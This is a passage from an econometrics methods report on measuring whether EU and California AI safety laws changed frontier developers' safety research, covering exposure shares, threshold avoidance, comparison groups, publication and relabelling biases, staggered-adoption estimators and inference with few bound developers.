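Frey and Presidente fixed their EU shares in 2010, six years before the EU adopted its privacy regulation, and multiplied them by an indicator for 2018 onwards. A study of AI developers can't use shares from that long before regulation, because few companies earned much from general-purpose models before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. EU negotiators agreed the computation threshold in December 2023, so 2023 is the obvious base year. xAI and DeepSeek were new that year and have no meaningful 2023 share, but leaving them out of this regression is safer than giving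 them a share from 2025. An old share also measures later exposure with error, which will usually pull $\beta$ towards zero. That is preferable to using a later share, which could bias the estimate in either direction.

Now suppose, as another invented example, that $\beta$ is 5 papers per unit of exposure. One developer earned a share of 0.4 of its revenue in the EU before the rule and another earned 0.1. The regression attributes 5 × 0.4 = 2 extra papers to the rule at the first developer and 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 at the second, a difference of 1.5 papers. (A full unit of exposure would be a developer with all its revenue in the EU, so the 5 itself describes a company that may not exist.)

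The regression can't detect a response that all developers share. If the rule also caused every developer in the data to write 3 more papers regardless of its EU sales, $\phi_t$ would absorb the 3 papers and $\beta$ would still be 5. The true effect on the first developer would be 5 papers, but the estimated effect would be only 2. This matters a great deal for evaluation duties, because their cost hardly depends on EU sales. A small or zero $\beta$ on EU share could mean that the rule had no effect, or that it raised every developer's safety output by the same amount.

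### What a graded measure assumes

Callaway, Goodman-Bacon and Sant'Anna (2021) show in *Difference-in-Differences with a Continuous Treatment* that the ordinary parallel trends assumption does not justify reading the 1.5 papers as what a developer would gain if its EU share rose from 0.1 to 0.4.

With graded exposure, ordinary parallel trends means that, without the rule, developers at every level of exposure would have changed by the same amount as developers with none. Given some developers with zero exposure, that is enough to estimate the effect on the 0.4 group of having an exposure of 0.4 instead of zero, and likewise for the 0.1 group. But the two groups may respond differently to the same exposure. Write $ATT(a \mid b)$ for the average effect of exposure $a$ on developers whose actual exposure is $b$. Then

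$$ATT(0.4 \mid 0.4) - ATT(0.1 \mid 0.1) = \underbrace{ATT(0.4 \mid 0.4) - ATT(0.1 \mid 0.4)}_{\text{effect of more exposure}} + \underbrace{ATT(0.1 \mid 0.4) - ATT(0.1 \mid 0.1)}_{\text{difference between the groups}}.$$

In the example, the left-hand side is 2 − 0.5 = 1.5. Suppose that developers with a share of 0.4 have larger compliance departments and would have written 1.5 extra papers even with a share of 0.1. Then their additional exposure caused only 0.5 of a paper, and the remaining 1 paper comes from differences between companies that sell a lot in Europe and companies that sell less there.

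To remove the second term, Callaway and colleagues introduce "strong" parallel trends. For every level of exposure $x$,

$$E[Y_{i2}(x) - Y_{i1}(0)] = E[Y_{i2}(x) - Y_{i1}(0) \mid X_i = x],$$

where $Y_{it}(x)$ is the output developer $i$ would have in period $t$ with exposure $x$. In words, the developers that actually had exposure $x$ changed by as much as all developers would have changed, on average, if they had all had exposure $x$. This restricts how developers respond to the rule as well as how they would have grown without it. Data from before the rule can't test the extra part, because nobody had any exposure then.

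The single coefficient can also mislead by fitting a straight line to a response that isn't straight. Callaway and colleagues reanalysed a 1983 reform of Medicare, the American public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. The reform ended a subsidy for hospitals' labour costs but kept one for their capital costs, so hospitals with more Medicare patients lost more. The ratio of capital to labour rose by about 18 percent at affected hospitals, 1.5 times the increase implied by the single-coefficient regression. The effect rose steeply with Medicare share at low shares but fell slightly over most of the range. Callaway and colleagues take this decline as a reason to doubt strong parallel trends, the simple economic model behind the original study, or both.

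AI mandates could easily produce the same shape, with most of the response coming from being covered at all. So it makes sense to start by comparing all exposed developers with unexposed ones, which requires only ordinary parallel trends, and to treat any slope across EU shares as supporting evidence. Estimating a curve from a dozen developers is unlikely to work.

### When developers choose their exposure

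Developers can change their exposure by training below a threshold, withholding a model from the EU, restructuring, or signing a voluntary code.

Staying below a threshold is technically feasible. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing an existing model, for instance by training a small model on a larger one's outputs, can cut training computation by a factor of up to about ten. This could reduce a planned run of $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to $5 \times 10^{24}$, half the EU threshold. A developer could also spend more computation on inference (running the trained model). They estimate that raising inference computation to between 100 and 1,000 times the usual optimum can cut training computation by a factor of about 100. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviews existing threshold regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to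 inference.

Avoidance biases the estimate if the researcher classifies developers as bound or unbound after they have responded to the rule. In the example, output rose by an average of 12 papers among the 4 bound developers and 5 among the 8 unbound ones, so the estimate is 7. Suppose three of the bound developers gained 14 papers each and the fourth gained only 6, because it trained a smaller model to escape the rule and hired fewer safety researchers. If the researcher moves the fourth developer into the unbound group, the average gain becomes 14 for the bound group and (8 × 5 + 6) / 9 ≈ 5.1 for the unbound group. The estimate rises to 8.9 papers, though no developer's output has changed.

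The remedy is to keep the fourth developer in the group its earlier models would have put it in. Medical statisticians call this intention to treat, because clinical trials count patients in the group they were originally assigned to, whether or not they took the drug. The estimate then covers every developer the rule was likely to bind, including those that avoided it. This is usually more useful to a legislature, because avoidance is one of a law's effects.

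Withholding a model from the EU has a similar effect. If the developer also cuts safety work that it no longer needs to show a regulator, coding the developer as unbound slows the comparison group's growth and inflates the estimate. If its safety output would have grown quickly anyway, coding it as unbound raises the comparison group's growth and lowers the estimate. Classifying the developer by its 2023 status or EU share avoids both problems.

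Corporate restructuring is mostly a measurement problem. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how companies might place servers outside the EU or present commercial work as research to use the AI Act's research exemption. A company could also move its model into a subsidiary while its safety team stayed with the parent. Data organised by legal entity would then show a regulated subsidiary with no papers and an unregulated parent with many, and the estimate could turn negative even if the research had not changed. Treating each corporate group, as it stood before the rule, as one developer prevents this. A company could also avoid the rule by adapting someone else's model instead of training its own. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported in 2025 that the EU's AI Office knew of no modification large enough to give the company making it systemic-risk duties.

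Measuring exposure by whether a company signed the EU's Code of Practice creates two errors. Companies chose whether to sign, so the estimate could be too high if the signatories' safety research would have grown faster anyway. Counting Meta, which did not sign, as unbound would make the estimate too low if the rule raises Meta's output. Nobody can know in advance which error is larger.

If developers are holding models below a threshold of training computation, there should be unusually many models just under it and unusually few just over it. Economists call this pattern bunching. To measure it, a researcher fits a smooth curve to the counts away from the threshold and compares its prediction with the actual count just below the threshold. Suppose the curve predicts 4 models between $5 \times 10^{24}$ and $10^{25}$ FLOP and the actual count is 9. If models arrive independently at the predicted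 rate, the chance of 9 or more is about 2 percent. The chance of 7 or more is 11 percent, so a count of 7 would be weak evidence of bunching. If the threshold caused the pile-up, there should be none before the threshold became public and none below arbitrary figures such as $3 \times 10^{25}$.

The test has little power for AI models. Pistillo and Villalobos counted only around 20 models above $10^{25}$ FLOP at the end of 2024, and errors in estimated computation would blur any pile-up. A developer that cut its computation tenfold would land too far below the threshold to appear in the pile-up. Because one model above the threshold is enough to bind a developer, a study of developers also needs the distribution of each one's largest model, which has even fewer entries. Checking the history of every developer near the threshold is likely to reveal more than a histogram.

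There is little evidence so far that developers behave this way. Yew and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that firms' workarounds for the AI Act were barely documented, and they relied on precedents such as Chrysler designing a car in 2001 to count as a light truck under American environmental rules. No published study appears to have tested for bunching in training computation. The incentive is also uncertain. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some AI systems or add up to 17 percent to development costs. Only the second would matter much to a leading laboratory. Even then, a company that competes on having the best model would probably lose more by giving up capability than it would gain by avoiding the duties. Avoidance seems more likely at a mid-sized developer whose next model would otherwise use just over $10^{25}$ FLOP in training.

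### Which developers to compare with

Compute thresholds are designed to select the largest developers. Erben and colleagues recommend using them to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They count it as an advantage that training compute rises with a developer's financial resources, because the rules then apply to the companies with the most resources. This link between compute and money is the main difficulty in estimating a rule's effect, because the money that pays for a larger model can also pay for more safety researchers.

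Controlling for computation doesn't solve this. A regression can adjust for a difference between groups when both contain developers with similar values, but here nearly all the bound developers are above the threshold and nearly all the unbound ones are below it. The adjustment would be valid only if the relationship between computation and safety output were the same on both sides of the threshold. A researcher can check whether the larger unbound developers were increasing their safety output faster than the smaller ones before the rule. If they were, the bound developers, which are larger still, were probably increasing theirs even faster, and the estimate is too high.

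Smaller AI developers are the most natural comparison group because they hire from the same pool of researchers, respond to the same new methods and publish in the same places. But many of them have written few or no safety papers, and a company with two safety researchers may grow very differently from one with two hundred. The best candidates have largest models within about a factor of ten of the threshold, but they are also the most likely to avoid the rule or prepare for it. Smaller developers that provide general-purpose models in the EU must still meet the basic documentation duties, so comparing them with the largest developers estimates the added effect of the systemic-risk duties.

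The comparison group may also shrink. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, up from about 20 at the end of 2024. Many will come from developers that are already bound by the rules, but some will come from today's comparison group. The Commission can also change the threshold. Pinsent Masons noted in 2025 that raising it would fit the EU's push to simplify digital rules, while lowering it would take account of how much DeepSeek had achieved with less computation. A study should exclude a comparison developer's data starting on the date the developer becomes bound, or earlier if it was visibly preparing to comply.

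Developers without EU sales could provide the zero-exposure group that a graded design needs, because the AI Act may not bind them at all. But companies that sell nothing in such a large market tend to be new, specialised or focused on their home country, so they may not be comparable to developers that do sell there. The Medicare reform had the same problem. About 15 percent of hospitals were unaffected because they treated groups such as children or psychiatric patients, and Callaway and colleagues warn that these may not be a valid comparison for ordinary hospitals. California's law would also bind large American developers without EU sales, so a study that used them as a comparison for the AI Act would have to account for that. The group must include only developers that had no EU sales before the rule, since leaving the market because of the rule is itself a response to it.

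Chinese developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are closest to the bound developers in technical ambition, and they are closer in size than small start-ups are. DeepSeek is also open about its training, which makes its computation easier to estimate. But their legal status is unclear, because the EU duties may bind them if they offer their models in the EU. American export controls on chips also limit their computation, and Chinese AI regulation changes independently, so their safety output could easily rise or fall for reasons that don't affect OpenAI or Google. With two or three companies in the group, one such event could determine the result. They are worth a separate estimate but shouldn't be the only comparison.

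University groups are the weakest of the four comparison groups for estimating what a large laboratory would have done without the rule. Research exemptions leave almost all of them unbound, and they publish most of what they do, so they could show whether a new method or a surge of interest raised the number of papers across the field. But their output depends on grants, student numbers and academic calendars, and it doesn't grow when an AI company raises ten billion dollars. Many also write papers with company researchers, so the same paper could count in both groups.

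Smaller developers near the threshold are therefore the best main comparison group, and estimates using Chinese developers and university groups should be reported alongside the main estimate. If the estimate were 7 papers with one group and 1 with another, it would depend about as much on the choice of comparison group as on the rule. No statistical test could show which estimate was right, but comparing different kinds of research within the same developer would at least hold the company's size and funding constant.

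## Measure safety output when the rule also changes what is published

Comparing kinds of research within a developer requires data on that research, but outsiders mostly see only what the developer publishes. This is a serious problem when the rule being studied is about disclosure. The laws described earlier don't require developers to publish research papers. But a developer that has described a test in a mandatory report has already done much of the writing and has less left to keep secret, so it may publish studies it would otherwise have kept internal.

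Suppose a developer completes 30 safety studies a year and publishes 40 percent of them, so outsiders count 12. A rule then leads it to publish 60 percent. Outsiders now count 18, a rise of 50 percent, although the developer still completes 30 studies a year.

If $R$ is the number of studies a developer completes and $q$ is the share it publishes, outsiders see $Y = qR$. In logarithms, the rule's effect on published papers splits into two parts:

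$$\text{effect on } \log Y = \text{effect on } \log R + \text{effect on } \log q.$$

In the example, the first part is zero and the second is $\log(0.6/0.4)$. So even with parallel trends and no spillovers, a difference-in-differences estimate that exactly matches the effect on published papers can be wrong for the effect on research.

Publication counts can also understate growth in research, because a developer may publish less of its work if it expects a regulator or a court to use its findings against it. If a developer went from publishing 12 of 30 studies to publishing 12 of 36, outsiders would see no change even though its research had grown by 20 percent.

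Even a rough estimate of the publication rate can put bounds on the rule's effect. If a developer publishes between 40 and 60 percent of its studies and 18 papers appear after the rule, it completed between 30 and 45 studies. Assuming it would have stayed at 30 without the rule, the rule increased its research by between 0 and 50 percent. Developers know their own publication rates, and current or former staff might give a researcher an estimate in confidence.

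### What each outcome captures

In the table below, "system card" means a document that a developer releases with a model to describe the model's abilities, risks and testing.

| Outcome | What it captures | Who holds the data | How often new data appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | Research the developer chose to publish | Preprint servers, conferences, company websites, catalogues such as OpenAlex | Daily for preprints, yearly for each conference |
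| Safety share of all papers | Direction of published research | Same sources | Same |
| Papers weighted by citations | How much other researchers use the work | OpenAlex and similar catalogues | Continuously, but citations take years to accumulate |
| System cards and evaluations | Tests the developer reports | Developers' websites | With major model releases |
| Safety staff | People available for safety work | Developers; outsiders can estimate it from author lists and professional profiles | No public schedule |
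| Safety job postings | Plans to hire | Careers pages and firms that archive them | Daily |
| Compute spent on safety | Scale of safety experiments | Developers | No public schedule |
| Tested model behaviour | How safely the product acts | Anyone with access to the model | Whenever someone runs the tests |

Disclosure laws affect system cards most directly. A longer card published after California's law took effect might describe new tests, or tests the developer had run for years without reporting. The number of cards also rises with the number of models released, so evaluations per major model are a better measure than cards per year.

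Reports by outside evaluators don't fully avoid this problem. RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which relays a Reuters story from October 2026, says Anthropic reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by its new independent evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't require full editing but usually removes confidential information.

Staff numbers don't depend on publication, but reorganisations can distort them. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that Google is moving its 90-person AI responsibility team out of DeepMind and into global affairs. The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* says that staff learned on 6 August 2026 that some teams were leaving DeepMind for corporate Google. That was four days after the EU's enforcement powers began. A dataset that counted DeepMind employees could therefore show a loss of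 90 safety staff just after enforcement began, even if nobody had left the company. Counting staff across the whole corporate group avoids this error, but it would not show whether the team could do less from its new position, as critics fear.

Job postings reveal hiring plans earlier than staff numbers do, but one posting can fill several jobs or none. Companies also take old postings down, so researchers need to start archiving them before the rule takes effect. Compute would be a good measure of experimental effort if developers disclosed how much they used, but it would be hard to divide between safety and other work because the same training run can make a model both safer and more useful.

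Tests of model behaviour depend least on what developers disclose, provided that outsiders run them. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that independent testing does not always confirm what developers report. Outsiders should run the same tests on every developer's models and keep the questions private so that nobody can train on them. But a developer can make its model safer by copying another laboratory's published method, so better behaviour isn't proof of more research.

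Ready-made safety scores cover several companies on one scale, but they partly measure disclosure that the laws require. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranks nine developers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index* lists the index's six domains, two of which, safety frameworks and information sharing, overlap heavily with what the laws make developers publish. If the six domains counted equally, a law that raised a developer's score by one point in each of those two would raise its total by 0.33, about the gap between xAI, at 0.65, and last-placed Mistral, at 0.33. Scores are still safer to use than ranks, because a company can gain a place when a rival declines. Meta rose from sixth to fourth in the same edition in which xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

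### Existing counts of safety research

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The researchers considered papers that one of the companies had published on its website or whose first author it employed, then judged each paper's relevance from its title and abstract. Of the 80 papers, 31 concerned human feedback in training, 19 interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), 10 robustness and 9 safety evaluations.

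Small technical mistakes can change such a count a lot. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a web summary by the think tank IAPS, gives a total of 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues later found that their code had wrongly excluded relevant work, and the corrected total is 31 percent higher. Even an accurate count is weak evidence of how valuable the papers are. In a discussion of the summary on the forum LessWrong, one contributor called counting papers the state of the art for valuing laboratories' safety publications, but crude.

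*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) used a broader definition that includes policy research and work on products already in use. It counted 383 safety and reliability papers with authors at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or OpenAI between January 2020 and March 2025, using a language model to help classify them. Most of the analysis split each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. This prevents double counting, but a developer's total falls if it starts writing more papers with universities, even if its staff do as much research as before.

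After that adjustment, Google DeepMind had 969 generative AI papers, Microsoft 369, Meta and OpenAI 64 each, and Anthropic 62. About 16 percent of the five companies' papers were on safety and reliability. Google DeepMind published more safety papers than any of the six universities in the study, while Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety papers received the most citations.

Citation totals can depend on a single paper. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to be missing OpenAI's paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. All the OpenAI papers they did include had 17,709 citations in total. Their data source, OpenAlex, also had no papers from Anthropic, so a count based on OpenAlex alone would have shown no safety research from the company. They collected Anthropic's papers from its website instead.

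The most recent company comparison is Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026). Finke gathered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, and had a language model judge from the titles whether each was about safety. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and falling at Anthropic. But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic posts much of its safety work on a separate alignment site that Finke hadn't searched, so the fall could be partly due to where Anthropic publishes.

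None of these counts is ready for a difference-in-differences study. They cover the large developers that the rules bind, or probably bind, but not the smaller ones that would serve as a comparison. Delaney and colleagues' data end a year before the first EU duties on general-purpose models, and Strauss and colleagues' end four months before. A new study could use both to check its figures for the years before the rules.

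### Whether leading laboratories publish less

Leading laboratories probably publish a smaller share of their research than they used to, but the evidence is much better for research in general than for safety research.

Google began holding papers back in 2023. Fox Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, citing the Washington Post, reported that Google would release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its products. In 2025, t3n's *Weniger Transparenz bei Deepmind*, citing the Financial Times, described stricter reviews at Google DeepMind. El Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية*, citing Ars Technica, adds that the company imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

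Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that publication fell across their sample between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They suggest that the company may be withholding papers for competitive reasons, and that it has also shifted from pure research towards its Gemini product. If the second explanation is right, DeepMind may be doing fewer studies rather than withholding more of them. Stanford HAI found that AI publications as a whole kept growing in 2025, so the fall isn't general to the field.

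Companies have also become less open about their models. Stanford (2025) reports that the average score on its transparency index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The index changed its criteria and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, so the average exaggerates the decline. But Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, and Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model.

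El Balad says that DeepMind blocked two safety papers. One suggested that Gemini was less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4, and the other was about security flaws in ChatGPT. A source close to DeepMind replied that DeepMind doesn't stop security research but gives the affected company time to fix a flaw before publication. Two disputed cases are not enough to estimate a publication rate.

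These changes began before the mandates did. If large developers were already publishing a falling share of their safety research and smaller ones were not, parallel trends would fail for published papers even if they held for the research itself, and the estimate would be too low. An embargo also delays the data. A study that a laboratory finishes in January 2026 and holds for six months appears in July, so papers published in the first six months after California's law took effect may describe work done before it.

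### When the safety share rises but safety research doesn't

A general change in openness affects both the number of safety papers and the total number of papers. Dividing the first by the second removes this effect only if the developer changes its publication rate for safety research and other research in the same proportion.

A developer that publishes 12 safety papers and 48 capability papers has a safety share of 20 percent. If its capability papers fall to 24, the share rises to 33 percent, although the developer has published no additional safety work. The share can also stay the same when safety work increases. If safety papers doubled to 24 and capability papers doubled to 96, it would still be 20 percent.

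The ratio of safety papers to capability papers makes the difficulty clearer. With $R_S$ and $R_K$ for the studies of each kind that the developer completes, and $q_S$ and $q_K$ for the shares it publishes,

$$\frac{Y_S}{Y_K} = \frac{q_S}{q_K} \times \frac{R_S}{R_K}.$$

In the example, the ratio doubles from 12/48 to 12/24. The developer may have halved its capability research, which would be a change in research direction. Or it may have done the same research as before and withheld half of its capability papers.

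The second explanation is quite plausible for these companies. Commenters on Finke's analysis argued that leading laboratories rarely publish work that improves their best language models, while many still publish safety work. One added that DeepMind's share looks low partly because it publishes a lot of science unrelated to Gemini. A study should therefore report both counts alongside any share. It should treat a rise that comes mainly from fewer capability papers as weak evidence of a change in research direction.

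### Relabelling and classification errors

A mandate can create an incentive to describe existing work as safety research. This is possible because, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge, no clear line separates safety research from capabilities research. Their largest category, human feedback, includes methods that make chatbots more helpful as well as less harmful.

Two field-wide counts suggest how much the measured number of safety papers depends on the definition. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds 1,282 safety papers at ten academic venues in 2025 (6.4 percent of all papers there), up from 34 in 2020. *Brainrot* (2026) uses a broader definition at fewer venues and finds more than 2,000 in 2025, about 12 percent.

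When papers are classified by keyword, authors could move them into or out of the safety category by changing a few words. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords to sort 6,442 papers, labelling 2,874 as purely safety and 609 as mixed. Counting the mixed papers as safety would raise the safety total by 21 percent without any new research.

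The effect on an estimate depends on whether the errors change when the rule arrives. Suppose a classifier correctly detects a share $h$ of the $S$ true safety papers and wrongly includes a share $f$ of the $K$ others. It counts

$$M = hS + fK.$$

With 12 safety papers, 48 others, $h = 0.9$ and $f = 0.05$, the classifier counts 13.2 safety papers on average. If both error rates stay the same, it picks up 90 percent of any change in safety papers plus 5 percent of any change in the others, which is tolerable. But if the developers bound by the rule respond by putting safety language in more of their abstracts, and $f$ rises to 0.15, the average count rises to 18, which is 36 percent more, even though the developers have done the same research.

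To correct for this, researchers can draw random samples of papers from before and after the rule, for bound and unbound developers separately. The samples should include papers the classifier rejected, since otherwise there is no way to estimate $h$. Readers who don't know the company or the date then classify each paper from its methods and experiments, not its abstract. If $N$ is the total number of papers, the corrected count is

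$$S = \frac{M - fN}{h - f}.$$

This gives (13.2 − 3) / 0.85 = 12 before the rule and (18 − 9) / 0.75 = 12 after it. If a developer has only a few dozen papers, reading them all is simpler and more accurate. Researchers who use a language model as the classifier should also run one fixed version over every year, because a new version could change the error rates by itself.

### Which outcomes to use together

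A workable set for these laws is an automatic count of safety papers, a hand-checked count, a count of other papers, and the number of safety staff, all for the whole corporate group. The laws don't require developers to publish any of these. Different explanations predict different combinations:

| What the rule caused | Automatic safety count | Hand-checked safety count | Other papers | Safety staff |
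|---|---|---|---|---|
| More safety research | Up | Up | Either way | Usually up |
| More publication of the same safety research | Up | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Relabelling of existing work | Up | Unchanged | Unchanged if hand-checked | Unchanged, unless job titles change too |
| Fewer published capability papers | Unchanged | Unchanged | Down | Unchanged |
| Safety researchers moving to compliance work | Down | Down | Unchanged | Unchanged |

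The first two rows are the hardest to tell apart, because a team can do more research without growing, especially if AI tools speed up its work. If a paper appears in 2026 but tests only models from 2024, it may well report old work that the developer has just decided to release. In a confidential survey, safety researchers could report how many studies they finished each year and how many of those they published.

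Outside tests of model behaviour are worth adding to these four measures because they assess whether the products became safer, which many legislators care about most. If behaviour improves while the numbers of papers and staff stay flat, the rule may have led developers to apply existing methods more carefully.

Testing five outcomes also raises the risk of a false positive. If the rule had no effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 23 percent chance that at least one result would look significant at the 5 percent level. The study should therefore name its main outcome before anyone sees the data. The hand-checked count of safety papers is the best choice, but a rise in it should count as evidence of more research only if staff numbers or the survey also show an increase.

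## Estimate the effect with only a few bound developers

Once a study has measured its outcome, such as the hand-checked count of safety papers, the basic estimate takes only a few subtractions. It is harder to work out how far off that estimate could be by chance, because the state laws very likely bind only five developers, and the rule in the invented example binds four.

### The event-study regression

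With several years of data, a researcher can estimate a separate effect for each year. If a rule takes effect in year $b$ for every bound developer, the event-study regression is

$$Y_{it} = \alpha_i + \phi_t + \sum_{k \neq -1} \beta_k \, D_i \, 1[t - b = k] + \epsilon_{it}.$$

The developer effect $\alpha_i$ and period effect $\phi_t$ are the same as before, and $D_i$ again marks the bound developers. The term $1[t - b = k]$ equals 1 when year $t$ is $k$ years after the rule takes effect, and 0 otherwise. The rule's first year is $k = 0$, and $k = -3$ is three years before it.

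The sum leaves out $k = -1$, the last year before the rule, which makes that year the baseline. Each $\beta_k$ is the gap between bound and unbound developers in year $k$, minus the gap in the baseline year. In the invented example the gap grew from 10 papers to 17, so $\beta_0 = 7$. If the gap had been 9 papers in the year before the baseline, $\beta_{-2}$ would be −1. Estimates for years before the rule help reveal early responses, which the next section covers. A study with graded exposure replaces $D_i$ with $X_i$.

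### Paper counts and developers with none

To measure proportional effects, a researcher can use a Poisson regression, which is designed for counts:

$$E[Y_{it}] = \exp(\alpha_i + \phi_t + \beta \, D_i \times \text{Post}_t).$$

Here $\exp(\beta)$ is the bound developers' growth factor divided by the unbound developers'. In the example, this is 1.6 / 1.5 ≈ 1.067, an effect of 6.7 percent, which matches the effect of 2 papers calculated earlier. The event-study version replaces the last term with the sum from the previous equation.

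The Poisson regression also handles developers with no papers, for which the logarithm of the count is undefined. Some researchers add 1 to every count before taking logs, but then a developer that goes from 0 papers to 1 has the same measured growth as one that goes from 9 to 19. Adding 0.1 instead would give a different estimate. The Poisson regression takes the logarithm of the expected count, which can be positive even when the actual count is zero, so a developer with no papers before the rule and 3 afterwards stays in the data.

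A developer with no safety papers in any year contributes nothing to the estimate, because it has no proportional growth to measure. If 5 of the 8 unbound developers never published a safety paper, the comparison group would effectively be 3 developers. A study should report how many developers drop out this way. It should also note that this two-period estimate depends on each group's total papers, so the developers with the most papers have the most influence.

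The estimate is valid even if the counts don't follow a Poisson distribution, as long as the equation for their average is right. Estimating the uncertainty is a bigger problem. According to the guide *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022), very little is known about how the usual corrections perform in small samples for nonlinear models of this type.

### Rules that bind developers at different dates

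Many studies estimate one overall effect from a two-way fixed effects regression, which includes developer fixed effects $\alpha_i$, time fixed effects $\phi_t$ and a variable that switches to 1 when a developer becomes bound. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains why this regression works well with only two periods. The regression can fail when developers become bound in different years, for example because they cross a compute threshold at different times.

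Karim, MacKinnon and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Inference for CSDID Using the Cluster Jackknife*, illustrate the failure with three regions. The same structure works for three invented developers. Suppose their output would have stayed constant without the rule, and the rule adds these papers:

| Invented example | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A, bound from year 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
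| Developer B, bound from year 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Developer C, never bound | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average effect while a developer is bound is (2 + 8 + 2) / 3 = 4 papers, but the two-way fixed effects regression gives 2. Part of its estimate comes from comparing B with A between years 2 and 3. B gained 2 papers and A gained 6, so that comparison gives −4, although the rule raised output at both. Karim and colleagues call this a "forbidden comparison" because A was already bound, and the regression subtracts the growth in A's response as if it were an ordinary trend. In this example, A's effect of 8 papers gets a weight of zero. In longer datasets some weights can be negative, so the estimate could be negative even if the rule raised every bound developer's output.

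Brantly Callaway and Pedro Sant'Anna's estimator, from *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), leaves out the forbidden comparisons. It first groups developers by the year $g$ in which they became bound. For each group and each year $t$ from then on, it calculates

$$ATT(g,t) = E[Y_{it} - Y_{i,g-1} \mid \text{bound from } g] - E[Y_{it} - Y_{i,g-1} \mid \text{comparison group}],$$

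which is an ordinary difference-in-differences estimate with the year before $g$ as its baseline. It then averages the results. With C as the comparison, the three estimates are 2, 8 and 2, and their average is the correct 4.

The comparison group can include only developers the rule never binds, or it can also include those it hasn't bound yet. Karim and colleagues note that adding not-yet-bound developers may make the estimate more precise but requires that these developers don't respond before the rule binds them. A developer about to cross a compute threshold may well be preparing for the duties already, so never-bound developers are the safer choice.

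### Several laws that bind the same developers

Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator uses only the date each developer first becomes bound. This is a problem when studying AI laws, because several of them bind the same few developers in turn.

Suppose one law adds 3 papers in its first year and a second law adds 4 more the year after. The estimator gives 3 and then 7. These are the correct combined effects of the two laws, but a single law whose effect grew from 3 to 7 would produce the same estimates. A researcher might instead treat the second law as a new event and use the year before it as the baseline, which gives 7 − 3 = 4. That is the second law's effect only if the first law's effect would have stayed at 3 without it. If the first law's effect would have grown to 5, the second law would have added only 2 papers, and the estimate of 4 would be twice the true effect.

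Putting both laws in one regression doesn't solve this either. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2020), in *Two-way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences Estimators with Several Treatments*, show that each law's coefficient includes a weighted sum of the other law's effects. They propose an estimator that avoids this, but if both laws bind exactly the same developers, no comparison in the data can separate later growth in the first law's effect from the effect of the second.

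Five developers are subject to both the EU and California rules, and perhaps four are subject only to the EU's. Comparing the two groups would isolate California's effect if the effect of the EU rules had grown equally in both. If that is hard to believe, the study should report one combined effect for all the laws in force.

### Why ordinary standard errors are too small

A standard error measures how much an estimate would vary by chance. For the difference between two groups' average changes, it is

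$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \frac{\sigma_0^2}{N_0}},$$

where $N_1$ and $N_0$ are the numbers of bound and unbound developers, and $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$ are the standard deviations of their changes.

Researchers usually cluster standard errors by developer, which allows one developer's results in different years to be correlated. The software then estimates $\sigma_1$ from each bound developer's deviation from the bound group's average. With one bound developer, that deviation is zero, so the software leaves out most of the uncertainty. With four, the deviations must sum to zero, which makes them smaller on average than the true chance variation.

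*Inference with few treated units* (Alvarez, Ferman and Wüthrich, 2025) reports simulations with 100 untreated units and no real effect. A test that should have given a false positive 5 percent of the time gave one 84 percent of the time with one treated unit and 16 percent with four. The setting was fairly favourable, since the data were normally distributed and equally variable in both groups. Adding unbound developers doesn't fix the problem, and *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns that it may make false positives more common.

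The default standard errors for Callaway and Sant'Anna's estimator have the same weakness. Karim and colleagues assigned imaginary laws to American states and tested for effects on women's earnings. With two states treated early and two treated later, out of 8 or 16 in total, they found a false effect 18 to 19 percent of the time. They recommend the cluster jackknife, which leaves out each state in turn and calculates the standard error from how much the estimate moves. The jackknife reduced the false positive rate to between 4 and 8 percent. It works less well if only one developer became bound in a given year, because leaving that developer out removes the year's group from the average.

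### Four methods for a few bound developers

| Method | What it assumes | When it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | The rule could equally have bound any of the developers | The law selects developers by size |
| Conley and Taber's method | Chance variation is the same for bound and unbound developers | Output varies more at large developers, or few are unbound |
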